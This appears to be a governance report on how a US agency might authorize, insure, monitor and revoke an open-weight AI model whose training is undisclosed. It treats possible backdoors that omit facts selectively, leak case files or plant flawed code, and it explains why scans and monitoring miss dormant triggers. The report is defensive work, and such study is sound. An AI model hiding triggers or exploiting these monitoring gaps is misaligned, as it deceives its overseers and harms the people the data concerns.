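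Licenses can change between versions, so an agency cannot assume that the terms for Moonshot's K2 apply to K3. Moonshot no longer calls K3's license "modified MIT" (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

Suing a developer in China would be difficult even with a good claim. The Justice Department would normally have to bring the case for a federal agency, and would first have to persuade a US court that the court has jurisdiction over a company that may only have published a file online. The training records would probably be in China, where the Data Security Law of 2021 prohibits companies from giving data stored there to foreign courts without government approval, which the government would be very unlikely to give if it had ordered the backdoor. No treaty requires Chinese courts to enforce a US judgment, though they have enforced a few. The agency would have a better chance of collecting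 from a company with assets in the United States, such as Alibaba, than from a startup with none.

If a US contractor installs the model, the agency can instead ask the contractor to promise compensation. A US court could enforce that promise, but the contractor could pay only as much as its assets and insurance allowed. The contractor also cannot inspect the weights any better than the agency can, so it would have to charge for a risk it cannot estimate.

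### What the cloud host promises

An agency can also rent a Chinese model from a US cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), which offers many developers' models through its Bedrock service. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* lists AWS as the seller of Alibaba's Qwen models, but it classifies them as "Third-Party Content" and applies the license that came with each model. The agency would have a US seller, but Alibaba's disclaimers would still apply to the model.

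AWS promises more for its own AI services. It will defend customers against claims that the output infringes someone's intellectual property, according to ConductAtlas' *AWS Service Terms* (2026), a page that tracks changes to the company's terms. The list of covered services starts with Amazon's own Nova models, and an agency should not assume that it includes a third-party model. Microsoft and Google have made similar promises about intellectual property since 2023. But such promises would not cover losses from a leaked file or an investigation that failed because of a bad summary, whichever model produced the summary.

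The difference in testing matters more. According to AWS's *Generative AI Development Disclosure*, AWS had its own experts and independent evaluators test Nova Premier for dangerous capabilities in areas such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. These tests do not search for backdoors, but AWS also has Nova's training records because it trained the model. It would have Qwen's records only if Alibaba had shared them.

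Buying from a US developer does not transfer much of the loss either. Anthropic sells its closed models on Bedrock under its own terms. In the August 2025 version that AWS reproduces, Anthropic provides its services "as is", makes customers responsible for checking outputs, and indemnifies them only for intellectual property claims. The terms exclude indirect losses, and Anthropic's liability for most other losses cannot exceed the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If the office had paid $60,000, it could recover at most 1.2% of a $5 million loss.

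Kimi K3's license gives hosts a chance to negotiate for more protection. A company that sells access to the model must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if its group's revenue exceeds $20 million over 12 months. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* points out that almost all cloud platforms that resell models exceed this threshold. A host could ask for training records or a warranty against planted behavior in that negotiation, and pass the benefit on to its customers. The license does not require Moonshot to agree to either.

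### What an agency inherits from an authorized host

An agency that uses an authorized cloud service can inherit some of its controls, relying on the provider's assessment of them instead of doing its own. These might include the guards at the data center, the patching of the host machines and the destruction of old disks. The agency and the provider share responsibility for other controls, such as account management, where the provider supplies the account system and the agency decides who gets an account. The agency remains wholly responsible for some controls, such as a rule that investigators must read the whole file before closing a case.

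None of the inherited controls covers hidden behavior in the model, and inheriting them does not transfer liability. If the provider's guards fail, the contract determines what the provider pays, and the official who authorized the agency's system remains accountable for that decision.

### How far government bodies insure

The US federal government generally covers its own losses from public funds instead of buying insurance, because an organization of its size gains little from paying premiums. An agency usually needs authority from Congress to buy a policy, so the case-file office probably could not insure the summarizer. State and local governments often buy cyber insurance, sometimes through a pool with other public bodies, and federal contractors buy it too.

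Suppose a contractor runs the summarizer for the office and has promised to pay for any damage. Its ability to pay may depend on its insurance.

### The exclusions for state-backed attacks

Since March 2023, Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many insurers sell cyber cover, has required stand-alone cyber policies to exclude certain losses from state-backed attacks. According to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* (2026), policies must exclude losses from war and from state-backed attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security capabilities. Insurers can exclude more.

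*State backed cyber attack wordings* (Turk, 2024), by Lloyd's chief underwriting officer, sorts the clauses into seven types, four of which remain in general use. The last column of the table shows how they would apply to a backdoor that a foreign state planted in peacetime and that harmed only the contractor's system in the United States.

| Type | What the clause excludes | Effect on the contractor's claim |
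|---|---|---|
| 1 | All state-backed cyberattacks | Excluded |
| 2 | Attacks in war, and peacetime attacks that significantly impair a state | Not excluded, unless the harm to the office significantly impaired US security |
| 3 | As type 2, but without excluding peacetime losses outside the impaired state | Same as type 2, because the system is in the United States |
| 5 | As type 2 or 3, but with a threshold based on a state's use of force in response and broad damage to infrastructure | Probably not excluded |

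The contractor's claim also depends on whether a planted behavior counts as a cyberattack. Lloyd's Market Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1* (2023), a model clause of the broadest type, excludes losses from any "cyber operation". In a cyber operation, a state, or someone under its direction or control, uses a computer system to disrupt or degrade another system, or to copy, remove or manipulate information in a system.

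If a ministry ordered a developer to train a model to send case files abroad, the definition would seem to fit. The case is less clear if the model leaves a payment out of a summary, because the original file stays unchanged, though an insurer could argue that the model manipulated the information. The definition would not fit if the developer acted on its own. It would also fit poorly with the accidental side effect of censorship rules that CrowdStrike suspects in DeepSeek-R1, because the state would have influenced the training without using the model to attack anyone.

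The narrower *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4*, from the same month, excludes a peacetime operation only if it has a "major detrimental impact" on a state's functioning, through an essential service, or on its security or defense. One dropped fraud case would not meet this test. Exposing many defense informants might, as might a trigger that disabled hospitals across the country. The contractor is therefore most likely to lose its cover when the damage is greatest.

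### Who has to prove what

To use one of these exclusions, the insurer would normally have to prove that someone planted the behavior deliberately, that the developer or another identifiable party did so, and that this party acted for a state. If each were 70% likely given the one before, all three together would be about 34% likely, which is below the more than 50% that civil courts usually require. The insurer would also have no better access to training records in China than the agency has.

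The contractor must first show that the policy covers the event. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* explains that most cyber policies envisage a specific security event, such as unauthorized access. But the summarizer had permission to read the file and write the summary. The contractor would therefore want to prove that someone had planted a backdoor, though evidence pointing to a foreign government would help the insurer. The contractor would have the strongest claim if it could prove that there was a backdoor but nobody could prove who was behind it.

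The model clauses let both sides use any objectively reasonable evidence, which may include an official attribution by the government of the country where the affected computer is located. Here that is the US government, so if it publicly blames a foreign state, its own contractor could lose the insurance money meant to compensate a US agency.

Official attribution can also take a long time. The NotPetya malware hit companies around the world in 2017, and the United States and Britain blamed Russia the following year. Under an earlier model clause, *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1*, the insurer pays nothing while the government's attribution is pending. The 2023 version omits that rule.

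Courts have given little guidance. Merck, a US drug company, claimed $1.4 billion for damage from NotPetya under a property policy that excluded "hostile or warlike action". A New Jersey court ruled that the exclusion did not apply, and the insurers later settled. The law firm Simmons & Simmons cautions that an English court might decide differently, and that the newer cyber wordings are largely untested. Outside Lloyd's, many policies still use wording close to a clause from before the Second World War.

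### The exclusions for generative AI

Some newer exclusions don't depend on attribution. In January 2026, ISO, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced three optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. Together, they exclude bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Their definition of generative AI includes any model that is trained on data and can create content or responses, as quoted in Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

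The summarizer meets that definition no matter who trained it. If a leak led to an attack on an informant and he sued the contractor, the insurer could refuse to pay by showing that his injury arose from the model's output, without having to prove that the model had a backdoor.

The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" AI exclusion in policies covering directors' liability, professional errors and fiduciary liability. *AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026), a presentation to the Lloyd's market, gives a similar specimen clause that excludes claims arising from any AI product the policyholder uses, and even from a failure to meet a duty to contain AI. Under such a clause, the contractor would not regain cover by carefully restricting the model.

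Nobody yet knows how many insurers will apply these exclusions. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that AIG and Chubb can use ISO's forms. The insurance broker Marsh has said it will advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer excludes AI risks. Cyber insurers are mostly clarifying how their existing wording applies to AI instead of excluding it.

For now, most policies neither explicitly cover nor exclude AI. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk falls under such policies. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) describes how the research organization RAND studied insurers' regulatory filings and found that silence on AI keeps coverage possible but makes disputes more likely. A contractor with such a policy might be paid for an AI loss, but the agency shouldn't count on it.

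### Policies that cover AI failures

A few insurers explicitly cover AI failures. Munich Re insures both developers and users of AI against problems such as underperformance and invented facts, with limits of up to $50 million. AXA XL covers training-data poisoning, which is closer to the office's concern. However, it designed that cover for companies that develop their own AI applications, so a contractor that only downloads a model would need to check whether the policy applies to poisoning during someone else's training.

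Insurers often price policies for AI models by running simulations to see how often the model fails. This works for ordinary errors, but simulations, like an assessor's tests, can miss a backdoor whose trigger is unknown. A low premium is therefore weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

A backdoor also undermines the pooling of risk that makes insurance work. Suppose 1,000 policyholders each have a 1% chance of losing $5 million in a given year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims, or $50 million, and will rarely see more than 20. But if all 1,000 use the same model and one trigger would affect them all, the insurer might face a 1% chance of 1,000 claims at once. The expected cost is still $50 million, but the worst year costs $5 billion.

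Reuters reports that some insurers are discussing exclusions for events in which one model contributes to losses at many organizations. A contractor that wants insurance against a backdoor should therefore ask whether the policy covers such events, because a policy that covers one bad summary may exclude a failure that affects every customer's summaries at once.

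## The decision to authorize and the official who signs it

An official would still have to decide whether the case-file system may run, even if a contractor or insurer agreed to pay for damage from a backdoor. The official has a clean audit, a range of risk ratings and a list of restrictions, but no reliable way to tell whether the model has a backdoor.

### The possible decisions

NIST (2021) lists four decisions in its FAQ on the Authorize step. An authorization to operate lets a system run on stated terms for a set period. A common control authorization covers safeguards that several systems share, such as a data center's locks and guards. An authorization to use lets an agency rely on another organization's authorization package for a system that a federal body has already authorized. A denial keeps a new system from starting or halts all activity on one already running.

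The Defense Department's RMF instruction gives different examples from NIST's: an interim authorization to test, an ATO, an ATO with conditions, and a denial. The lists are closer than they seem, because NIST allows terms and conditions on any ATO and, although it rules out interim authorizations to operate, lets an official approve a short-term test in the system's real environment. In the department's AI guide, an ATO with conditions is the limited authorization for systems that skipped steps or lack adequate evidence, and the POA&M must list what is missing.

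With a test authorization, the case-file office could run the summarizer for two months on closed cases whose outcomes it already knows. Nobody would rely on the summaries, so the trial would do little harm, and it would reveal many ordinary errors. But if a backdoor's trigger never came up, the trial would reveal no more about the backdoor than the clean audit did.

If the office rented the model as part of a cloud service, the official could issue an authorization to use, but would still have to judge the office's own use. Under SP 800-37, as quoted in Rise8's *Policy*, the customer organization accepts the information in the provider's package, which is different from accepting the provider's conclusion. A package good enough for public brochures might not be enough for files that name informants.

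If the office hosts the model itself, an ATO with conditions is usually the better form of approval. The office's protection against a backdoor comes from its restrictions, so the authorization should depend on them. This applies even when a clean audit arguably meets the guide's standard for an ordinary ATO, which is only that the evidence support "reasonable acceptance" of the remaining risk. Staff should be able to check each condition, as they can with "the host has no outbound connection" but not with "users will stay alert to errors."

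The official also has to choose when the authorization ends. Air Force authorizations last up to three years unless the system or the threat changes (Porchia and Finkenstadt, 2025, *Unpacking the Authority to Operate (ATO) Process*). One year would be more sensible for an unverifiable model. Detection tools may improve in that time, and more may become known about the developer, though repeating the same tests would add little.

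### Who must agree when the risk is high

Before an official issues an authorization to operate (ATO) for a system rated high or very high risk, the chief information officer (CIO) of that defense organization must review it and record whether they concur. The instruction does not state that the CIO's disagreement blocks the ATO, but the CIO can give directions.

Some services also assign signing authority by risk level. In a September 2024 memorandum, the Department of the Air Force (2024) allows subordinate authorizing officials to sign when the residual risk is moderate or lower. Senior authorizing officials must approve every POA&M for high or very high risk and oversee any case in which a risk previously rated moderate or low rises to those levels.

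This division works well when the rating comes from evidence. But a clean audit of an unverifiable model can support a low, moderate or high rating, depending on what staff assume about the developer. That assumption would also determine whether a subordinate official can sign alone, so staff under pressure to deploy would have a reason to choose one that lets them avoid the senior official and the CIO.

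To prevent this, the office can send the package to the official who would have to sign if the risk were at the top of its plausible range. Another rule in the instruction supports this approach. For requirements, acquisition and testing, the risk to a system must match the most severe threat to any of its components, so a well-protected server cannot offset doubts about the model.

The obvious drawback is delay. Porchia and Finkenstadt write that the Air Force's older, centralized process created a bottleneck because senior officials had to approve minor decisions as well as major ones. Those officials were also often several layers away from the people who used the system. But relatively few models would need a senior official's approval, because the risk from a single event is typically rated no higher than its impact. If the worst outcome is moderate, the senior official does not need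 to be involved, whatever staff believe about the developer.

These rules may change soon. Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's CIO, said the department is overhauling the RMF and the ATO process, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon CIO Says RMF, ATO Reforms Underway*.

### Why a suspected backdoor does not fit the POA&M

Under the Defense Department's AI guide, system administrators respond to a high or critical scan finding by hardening the system, and AI scientists or data engineers then retest the model. If the finding remains, the official must either refuse authorization or justify the deployment and note the remaining risks in the POA&M.

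This works for a known flaw. Suppose a scanner finds a serious vulnerability in a library on the summarizer's host, and the vendor has no patch yet. Staff can name the vulnerability in a POA&M entry, explain that a firewall blocks the only route to it, and give the date the vendor expects to release the patch. They close the entry when they install the patch.

An entry for a suspected backdoor would be almost empty, because the audit found no weakness to describe and nobody knows what to repair. Staff could also never close the entry, because even if they found and removed one trigger, another might remain.

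If the office still had to fill in the form, it might enter the date of the next scan and close the item after another clean result. The record would then show the risk as resolved, though nothing had changed. The office might instead leave the entry open for years, until reviewers learned to skip it. The guide makes the first mistake more tempting because it elsewhere requires unmitigated risks from tailoring the controls to be "tracked and closed" through the POA&M.

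Accepted risks need no POA&M entry. Under the final public draft of NIST's SP 800-37, from October 2018, an accepted deficiency instead stays in the assessment report, and staff monitor it for changes in threat, vulnerability, likelihood or impact. In its FAQ, NIST adds that organizations should consider compensating controls (substitute safeguards) for risks they cannot mitigate. Accepting the risk suits a backdoor better than a POA&M entry does because it requires no closing date. But here too, NIST assumes that assessors have found the deficiency, and a backdoor may only be suspected.

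The office can solve most of the problem by recording different things in different places. The missing training records are a real deficiency, which assessors can describe. The POA&M can list them with a request to the developer, a person responsible and a date for considering a replacement model. It can also list any restriction that engineers have not finished installing. The possibility of a backdoor belongs in the assessment report and in the document that the official signs. For the case-file system, that document might read:

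"The developer has not disclosed how it trained this model, and no available test can show that the model has no backdoor. I accept its use because it can read only one file at a time, has no outbound connection and cannot change records, and because investigators must read the whole file before closing a case. I judge the worst plausible damage to be $5 million. The office can return to its old search tool within a day."

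Staff could start pasting such a statement into every package as boilerplate. The details about this system are the best protection against that, since the official would have to correct any that were wrong. If the developer later supplied its training records, the office could close the POA&M item, but the first sentence of the statement would need only a small change because the records would not verify the model.

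### What makes an acceptance valid

Without a named owner, everyone involved could do their job properly and nobody would be responsible for the result. The engineers would have installed the model as instructed, the assessors would have run the required tests, and the developer would have disclaimed all liability in its license. According to NIST, only the authorizing official can accept the risk, and the official cannot delegate that decision, though a representative can do the rest of the work.

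NIST also bars the system's owner from being its authorizing official, to avoid a conflict of interest. A Carnegie Mellon University presentation (2023) describes the incentive behind such conflicts in defense programs. Program managers answer for performance, compliance, cost and schedule, and trading these goals off against each other leaves residual risks. A manager who needed the summarizer running by June would not be the best judge of whether a backdoor was an acceptable risk.

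A fully independent official gains nothing from the system and so may refuse it too readily. The Defense Department recommends choosing authorizing officials from the senior leaders of business and mission organizations, not only from CIO offices, so that they weigh security against the mission. Practice varies in civilian agencies. At the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, for example, the CIO is the authorizing official, according to its RMF guidance.

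Even when the right official signs, the acceptance of risk is meaningful only if that official has authority over the system, enough information, and the ability to bear or limit the harm.

Defense authorizing officials must be government personnel, and their expertise in the technology must be a factor in their selection. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *CA-6 Security Authorization* reproduces an older version of NIST's authorization control, which says that authorizing officials should also oversee the system's budget or be responsible for the mission it supports. An official with neither role could authorize the summarizer but could not fund a second tool to check it or order investigators to read whole files.

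An official's authority to accept a risk is harder to establish when other people would suffer the harm. An informant whose name leaked would suffer far more than the official, but was never asked to accept the risk. OMB has officials consider the risk to individuals and other organizations, which lets them accept it on the government's behalf, but those affected still haven't consented. If the files belong partly to another agency, its official could join the decision through what NIST calls a joint authorization, in which several officials accept the risk together and agree on the terms.

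The official needs to know what the assessors could not establish. An official who reads only "no findings, moderate risk" has not knowingly accepted the possibility of a backdoor. The Defense Department also requires authorizing officials to verify that their decisions use the best available cyber intelligence or commercial threat information. Intelligence about the developer may change the estimated probability of a backdoor more than another scan would.

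A defense authorizing official can downgrade or revoke an authorization at any time, but this limits harm only if the office can work without the model and someone is likely to notice the harm before it becomes irreversible. When risks remain, the official must also tell operators about the potential effects. For the case-file system, this means telling investigators that a summary may leave out facts selectively, so that they don't treat omissions as random.

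A more basic objection is that nobody can accept a risk without knowing its size. OMB requires officials to determine the risk as well as accept it, and an official who cannot estimate the chance of a backdoor has arguably determined very little. This objection is strong if the possible damage has no limit, because the official would be accepting any harm the model might do. It is weaker if the restrictions cap the damage at $5 million, because the official can then decide that the office could survive the loss and that the benefits justify the risk, without claiming to know how likely the loss is.

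The official who signs is also less accountable in practice than it may appear. Defense authorizing officials' risk duties count toward their annual performance evaluations, but a model's hidden behavior might first be triggered five years later, when someone else holds the post. NIST lists a change of authorizing official as one event that might prompt a new review. For an unverifiable model, the new official should read and renew the written risk acceptance, because it rests heavily on the previous official's judgment.

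### Risk owners outside the US government

Other frameworks also require someone to take responsibility for the risk, but they divide that responsibility differently. ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard that many companies follow to manage information security, requires an organization to identify an owner for each risk. The owner approves the plan for treating the risk and accepts any risk that remains.

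| System | Who accepts the risk | What the person accepts |
|---|---|---|
| US RMF | The authorizing official | The risk of running a whole system, before it starts |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | The risk owner | What remains of a particular risk after treatment |
| UK government | A senior risk owner for the service | The service's security risk throughout its life |
| Australian government | The authorising officer | The risk of running a whole system, sometimes with constraints |

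The ISO approach suits an unverifiable model in one way, because an organization can enter "the model may have a backdoor" in its risk register without waiting for an assessor to find a flaw. But a system's risks may have different owners, and each owner could accept a small part without anyone deciding whether the whole system should run. An ISO certificate also covers how the organization manages security, so it does not show that a certified host's models are safe.

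British central government departments follow principles called Secure by Design, which make senior people responsible for a digital service's security risks from planning to retirement. The Ministry of Defence adopted its own version in 2023 to replace accreditation, in which a specialist formally approved each system. A senior information risk owner, usually a member of top management, oversees information risk across the organization. Continuous responsibility suits a model whose hidden behavior may be triggered years after launch. The drawback is that the service may be able to start without the owner's signature.

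Australia's system is closest to the American one. Under its Information Security Manual, the authorising officer for systems up to the Secret level is the organization's chief information security officer or a delegate. For Top Secret systems, it is the head of the Australian Signals Directorate or a delegate. The officer can authorize a system with constraints on its use, much like an American ATO with conditions. The main difference is that the Australian officer can delegate the decision. This saves time for routine systems, but it could leave the decision about an unverifiable model to someone with less power to restrict the model's use.

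### The Chief AI Officer's waiver

Federal agencies have another decision-maker for some AI systems. In April 2025, OMB Memorandum M-25-21 set minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The practices include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring and human oversight. The memorandum does not apply to AI in national security systems.

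An agency's Chief AI Officer can waive one or more of these practices for a particular use after determining in writing that following them would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must track its waivers, report them to OMB and publish summaries.

The case-file summarizer might be high-impact if investigators closed cases based on its summaries. It would be less likely to qualify if they had to read the whole file first. A rule requiring this would limit the damage from a backdoor, but it could also take the system out of the memorandum's strictest category.

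A system with a waiver still needs an ATO. Suppose the office needs the summarizer urgently and the Chief AI Officer waives the pre-deployment testing. The authorizing official then has less evidence but still has to decide whether the system may run. The danger is that each official relies on the other. The authorizing official may take the waiver to mean that the AI specialists have accepted the model's risks, while the Chief AI Officer assumes that the security review covers backdoors.

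The same gap can appear when nobody needs a waiver. The office can meet the minimum practices by running every required test on an unverifiable model and writing a complete impact assessment, yet still not know whether the model has a backdoor, and this would not be flagged under either official's process.

One remedy is a joint authorization, which would require the authorizing official and the Chief AI Officer to agree on the terms, but sharing responsibility can make each signer feel less responsible. In a simpler arrangement, the authorizing official accepts the risk that the model has a backdoor, and the Chief AI Officer states in the authorization package which practices the office completed and which it waived. If they disagree about whether the model is acceptable, the agency head can settle it, since FISMA gives the agency head final responsibility.

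### Sabotage that looks like poor performance

According to the Defense Department's AI guide, authorizing officials "are not responsible for model performance", although performance figures should inform their decisions. This is sensible for ordinary errors, because a security official has no special ability to judge whether a summary is good enough for a fraud investigator. The guide refers readers to the department's Responsible AI Toolkit for performance.

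But a backdoor in the summarizer would look like an ordinary error. If the model leaves out a payment, the head of investigations may attribute the omission to the model's normal error rate, and the security team sees no intrusion, forbidden connection or altered record. Both could be right about what they checked even if an adversary chose which payments the model left out.

*Risk Management*, a self-assessment page from the Defense Department's Chief Digital & Artificial Intelligence Office, has the same gap. It includes questions about who the authorizing official for deployment is and whether the organization has plans for AI-specific security incidents, but none of its essential questions covers who decides whether a bad output was a security incident.

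The office can divide responsibility for the model's errors between two officials. The head of investigations would be responsible for the overall error rate, because that person knows how many mistakes the work can tolerate. The authorizing official would be responsible for the risk that someone deliberately chose which errors the model makes. This fits the RMF because staff rate each system for integrity as well as confidentiality, and a summary that omits facts to protect someone fails on integrity, however good the summaries are on average.

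Staff then need a rule for passing errors from one owner to the other. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 summaries and find serious omissions in 20, the 2% that the office had decided to tolerate. One company appears in 10 of the files, and four of the flawed summaries are about it. If the errors were unrelated to the company, the chance of four or more would be about 1 in 44,000. Coincidence would be an unlikely explanation even if the reviewers had compared several hundred such companies.

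A report that gave only the 2% would not show this. The office should record who or what each error favored, and send any unusual cluster to the security team even if the overall rate is acceptable. Unlike the clean audit, the cluster would give the authorizing official something specific to investigate. It would not prove sabotage, since the company's files might be longer or more complicated.

This rule works only if errors repeat. If the backdoor affected one important file and then stayed inactive, no pattern would appear. The authorizing official would still own that risk, and the requirement to read the whole file before closing a case would be the main protection.

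### A worked example with one model and two uses

In this constructed example, an Air Force office has downloaded an open-weight model whose developer has not disclosed how it was trained. The hash matches, the model handled 10,000 test documents without a failure, and a scanner that detects 30% of backdoors found nothing. After the clean scan, the office considers any probability of a backdoor from 0.07% to 15.6% plausible, as in the earlier calculation.

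Two teams want to use this model. One wants summaries of 8,000 public comments on a plan to extend a runway. The other maintains the software that tracks when aircraft are due for inspection. It wants the model to write changes to that software and merge them into the version in use without a person's approval.

| | Summarizing public comments offline | Writing code with merge rights |
|---|---|---|
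| Impact level | Confidentiality low, integrity moderate, availability low | Confidentiality moderate, integrity high, availability high |
| Controls | No network connection, unchanged originals, plain-text output, a conventional program that lists comments on set topics | A separate environment for writing code, automated tests, a security scanner, logs, a way to restore the old version |
| What stays unbounded | How often the model omits or slants an argument, especially if a commenter knows a trigger | What merged code can do with the inspection system's permissions, and how long a flaw goes unnoticed |
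| Decision | ATO with conditions | Denial |
| Conditions | Staff read 400 random comments in full and answer no objection from a summary alone | For a new proposal: no merge rights, and no code that runs on the inspection system |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or when the comment analysis ends if that is sooner | None; the denial stands until the official approves a new proposal |
| Signatory | A subordinate authorizing official, with the head of planning responsible for accuracy | A senior authorizing official; an approval at high risk would also need the CIO's recorded view |

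Reading every comment would take about 800 hours at six minutes each. Using the summaries would reduce this to about 200 hours, including the time staff spend reading 400 comments in full. At $75 an hour, the office would save $45,000. In the worst plausible case, the model hides a serious objection, a court finds that the office ignored it, and the office spends $200,000 redoing the analysis. Using the model is worthwhile if the chance of that loss is below 22.5%, and all plausible estimates of that chance are.

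The restrictions do not stop the model from slanting a summary. The official can accept this risk because the original comments survive, the office can repeat the work, and nobody's safety depends on the result. The impact is at most moderate, so under the Air Force memorandum a subordinate official can sign even if staff suspect the developer. The POA&M lists the missing training records, and the signed decision states that the model may have a backdoor.

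The coding team expects to save $1 million a year. But a planted flaw could make the software skip an inspection, which might destroy a $60 million aircraft and kill its crew. Considering only money, the system is worthwhile only if the chance of such a loss is below about 1.7%. Much of the plausible range for that chance is higher, and the possible deaths are a reason to use the worst-case rule regardless.

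The coding team's controls are real, but most of them apply only before the code is merged. Once the code is part of the inspection system, it runs with that system's permissions. Automated tests check only the cases someone thought to include, and the scanner checks only for known types of flaws. The clean audit is also less relevant here than it was for the comments, because its 10,000 test documents were ordinary prose and so give no upper limit on how often the model writes bad code.

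Human programmers also make dangerous mistakes and occasionally plant backdoors, and many software teams don't let them merge important code without a second person's approval. Requiring the same approval for the model's code therefore applies a familiar standard. Human approval alone would not make the proposal safe enough, though, because a reviewer could miss a subtle flaw.

A narrower proposal might succeed. The model could write scripts that produce test data and internal reports on a separate machine, with a person reviewing each script. If this saved $400,000 a year and the worst plausible damage was $2 million, it would be worthwhile as long as the probability of that damage was below 20%. The official could then grant a six-month ATO with conditions. One condition should be that nobody copies the scripts into the inspection system, because the $2 million estimate holds only if they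 stay out of it.

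## Monitoring and reuse after authorization

After the official signs the authorization, staff must keep checking that its conditions hold. Under the RMF's continuous monitoring rules, they track changes to the system, retest its controls on a schedule and report the results to the official. The Defense Department's AI guide requires a review of the controls at least once a year and recommends vulnerability and code scans whenever an office adds a new model.

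Carroll writes that continuous monitoring became a formal requirement in 2014 but remains one of the parts of the RMF that agencies carry out least consistently. An authorizing official may be responsible for hundreds of systems with only a handful of staff, so officials tend to grant authorizations for one to three years and review a system again when its authorization expires.

### Reauthorization and the continuous ATO

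A significant change is supposed to go back to the official sooner, but Carroll points out that the rules do not define "significant" precisely. A program manager with an update ready can install it and defend the decision later, or hold it for months while users work with known flaws.

Under a continuous authorization to operate (cATO), the authorizing official approves the process that produces the software rather than one finished version. Developers can then release any update that passes the automated checks without a new authorization. Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, established a cATO in 2018. The Defense Department's 2024 criteria require continuous monitoring, active cyber defense and a development process with built-in security testing.

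A cATO works well for the summarizer's host, because engineers can patch it the day a fix comes out, but less well for the model. A reviewer can see which lines changed in an update to ordinary code, but not what a new weights file will do differently. The 10,000 clean test results apply only to the old file, even if the developer calls the new one a minor update. The office should treat every new weights file as a significant change. It should do the same when it gives an unchanged model a new data source or permission, because the official accepted the risk based on what the model could reach.

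In its AI guide, the Defense Department says that its CIO and its AI office still have to establish cATO criteria for AI systems.

### The Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct

The Defense Department (Department of War, 2025) announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct in September 2025. The department criticized the RMF for relying too heavily on static checklists and manual work, and promised automated, continuous risk management instead. The Construct has five phases and ten principles, including continuous monitoring, automation and the reuse of assessments.

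The DoD CIO's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, a one-page chart, retains the RMF's steps. Its design phase covers Prepare, Categorize and Select, and its build, test, onboard and operations phases correspond to Implement, Assess, Authorize and Monitor, respectively.

The larger change is that a cybersecurity service provider, an organization that defends military networks, watches the system. Before the system goes live, the provider reviews its risk and validates its most important controls. The provider can then connect the system fully, or partially with isolation and extra sensors. During operations, automated dashboards show the risk in real time, and the provider's watch officer decides whether to disconnect a system when the risk is high. Partial connection would be a sensible default for an unverifiable model, because isolation limits the damage from a backdoor that the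 sensors miss.

The Construct is only partly in effect. Federal News Network's *NAVWAR cyber directorate’s mission to secure, survive, comply* (2026) reported in February that the department had not yet released its RMF update. In July, the DoD CIO's policy library still listed the existing RMF instruction. Carroll wrote in August that it was too early to assess the Construct's results. She expects it to work best for cloud applications that fit the department's existing shared services but leaves open whether it will help with the newest AI systems.

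The department also lacks some of the information needed for real-time monitoring. In December 2026, Ryan McArthur, an official in the CIO's office, complained of having to make decisions from "three-month-old Excel sheets", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Seeks to Modernize IT Beyond Network Consolidation*. He said the department had to simplify its systems before it could automate them. The reform may also lose its leader, as MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Kirsten Davies Tapped as Acting White House Cyber Director* reports that it is unclear whether Davies will remain the department's CIO.

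### What monitoring can see of a fixed weights file

Continuous monitoring works for ordinary software partly because researchers keep publishing newly discovered flaws, so a later scan can find a flaw in a library that has not changed. There is no comparable catalog of known triggers for scanning AI models.

The weights file also stays the same, so repeating the hash check cannot reveal a backdoor that was there on the first day.

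According to the guide, monitoring detects "deviations from expected, trained behavior". This works poorly for a backdoor, because the developer trained the backdoor into the model too. The office can base its expectations only on what it has seen the model do, probably without the trigger. Staff therefore have to look for the backdoor's effects.

Monitoring can detect some effects of hidden behavior. The host blocks and logs any attempt by the model to open a connection or delete a record. Staff can also measure a drop in accuracy on test cases with known answers, although if the model file has not changed, the more likely cause is a change in the software around it. Monitoring cannot detect a dormant trigger, and even an active one may cause only an error that looks ordinary.

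A record without incidents is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. Suppose the office puts the probability of a backdoor at 3.7% and thinks monitoring would have a 10% chance each year of revealing one. After a year without incident, Bayes' rule lowers the probability to about 3.3%, and after five such years to about 2.2%. The probability should fall even less if whoever planted the backdoor may be saving it for a crisis.

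Under the guide, officials may accept the risk of not monitoring an AI system in certain cases. They must justify the decision in the POA&M and in an Exception to Policy, a formal permission to depart from a rule. This could make sense for a device used offline in the field for a few weeks. The offline summarizer of public comments could also run without live monitoring if its host saved every input and summary. The exception would be hard to justify for an unverifiable model with access to anything sensitive, because the office would lose the few traces a backdoor might leave.

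### When to revoke the authorization

The official can stop a system without proof of sabotage. The written acceptance gives the grounds for running the model, so a reasonable test is whether those grounds are still true. The office could decide in advance how to respond to the most likely cases.

| Event | What it may mean | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The host blocks an attempt to contact an outside server | The model is acting outside its task, whether or not anyone intended it | Suspend use until staff find the cause |
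| The hash changes without a recorded update | Someone has altered or replaced the file, or the disk is faulty | Isolate the host and investigate |
| Another organization demonstrates a trigger in the same weights file | The office's copy has the same backdoor | Revoke the authorization |
| Errors cluster around one company | Sabotage, or files that are unusually hard to summarize | Stop using summaries for that company's cases and investigate |
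| A condition of the authorization no longer holds | The official's grounds for accepting the risk have gone | Suspend use until staff restore it or the official agrees to new terms |

Agreeing early helps because people who have relied on a model for two years will have reasons to explain away an odd result.

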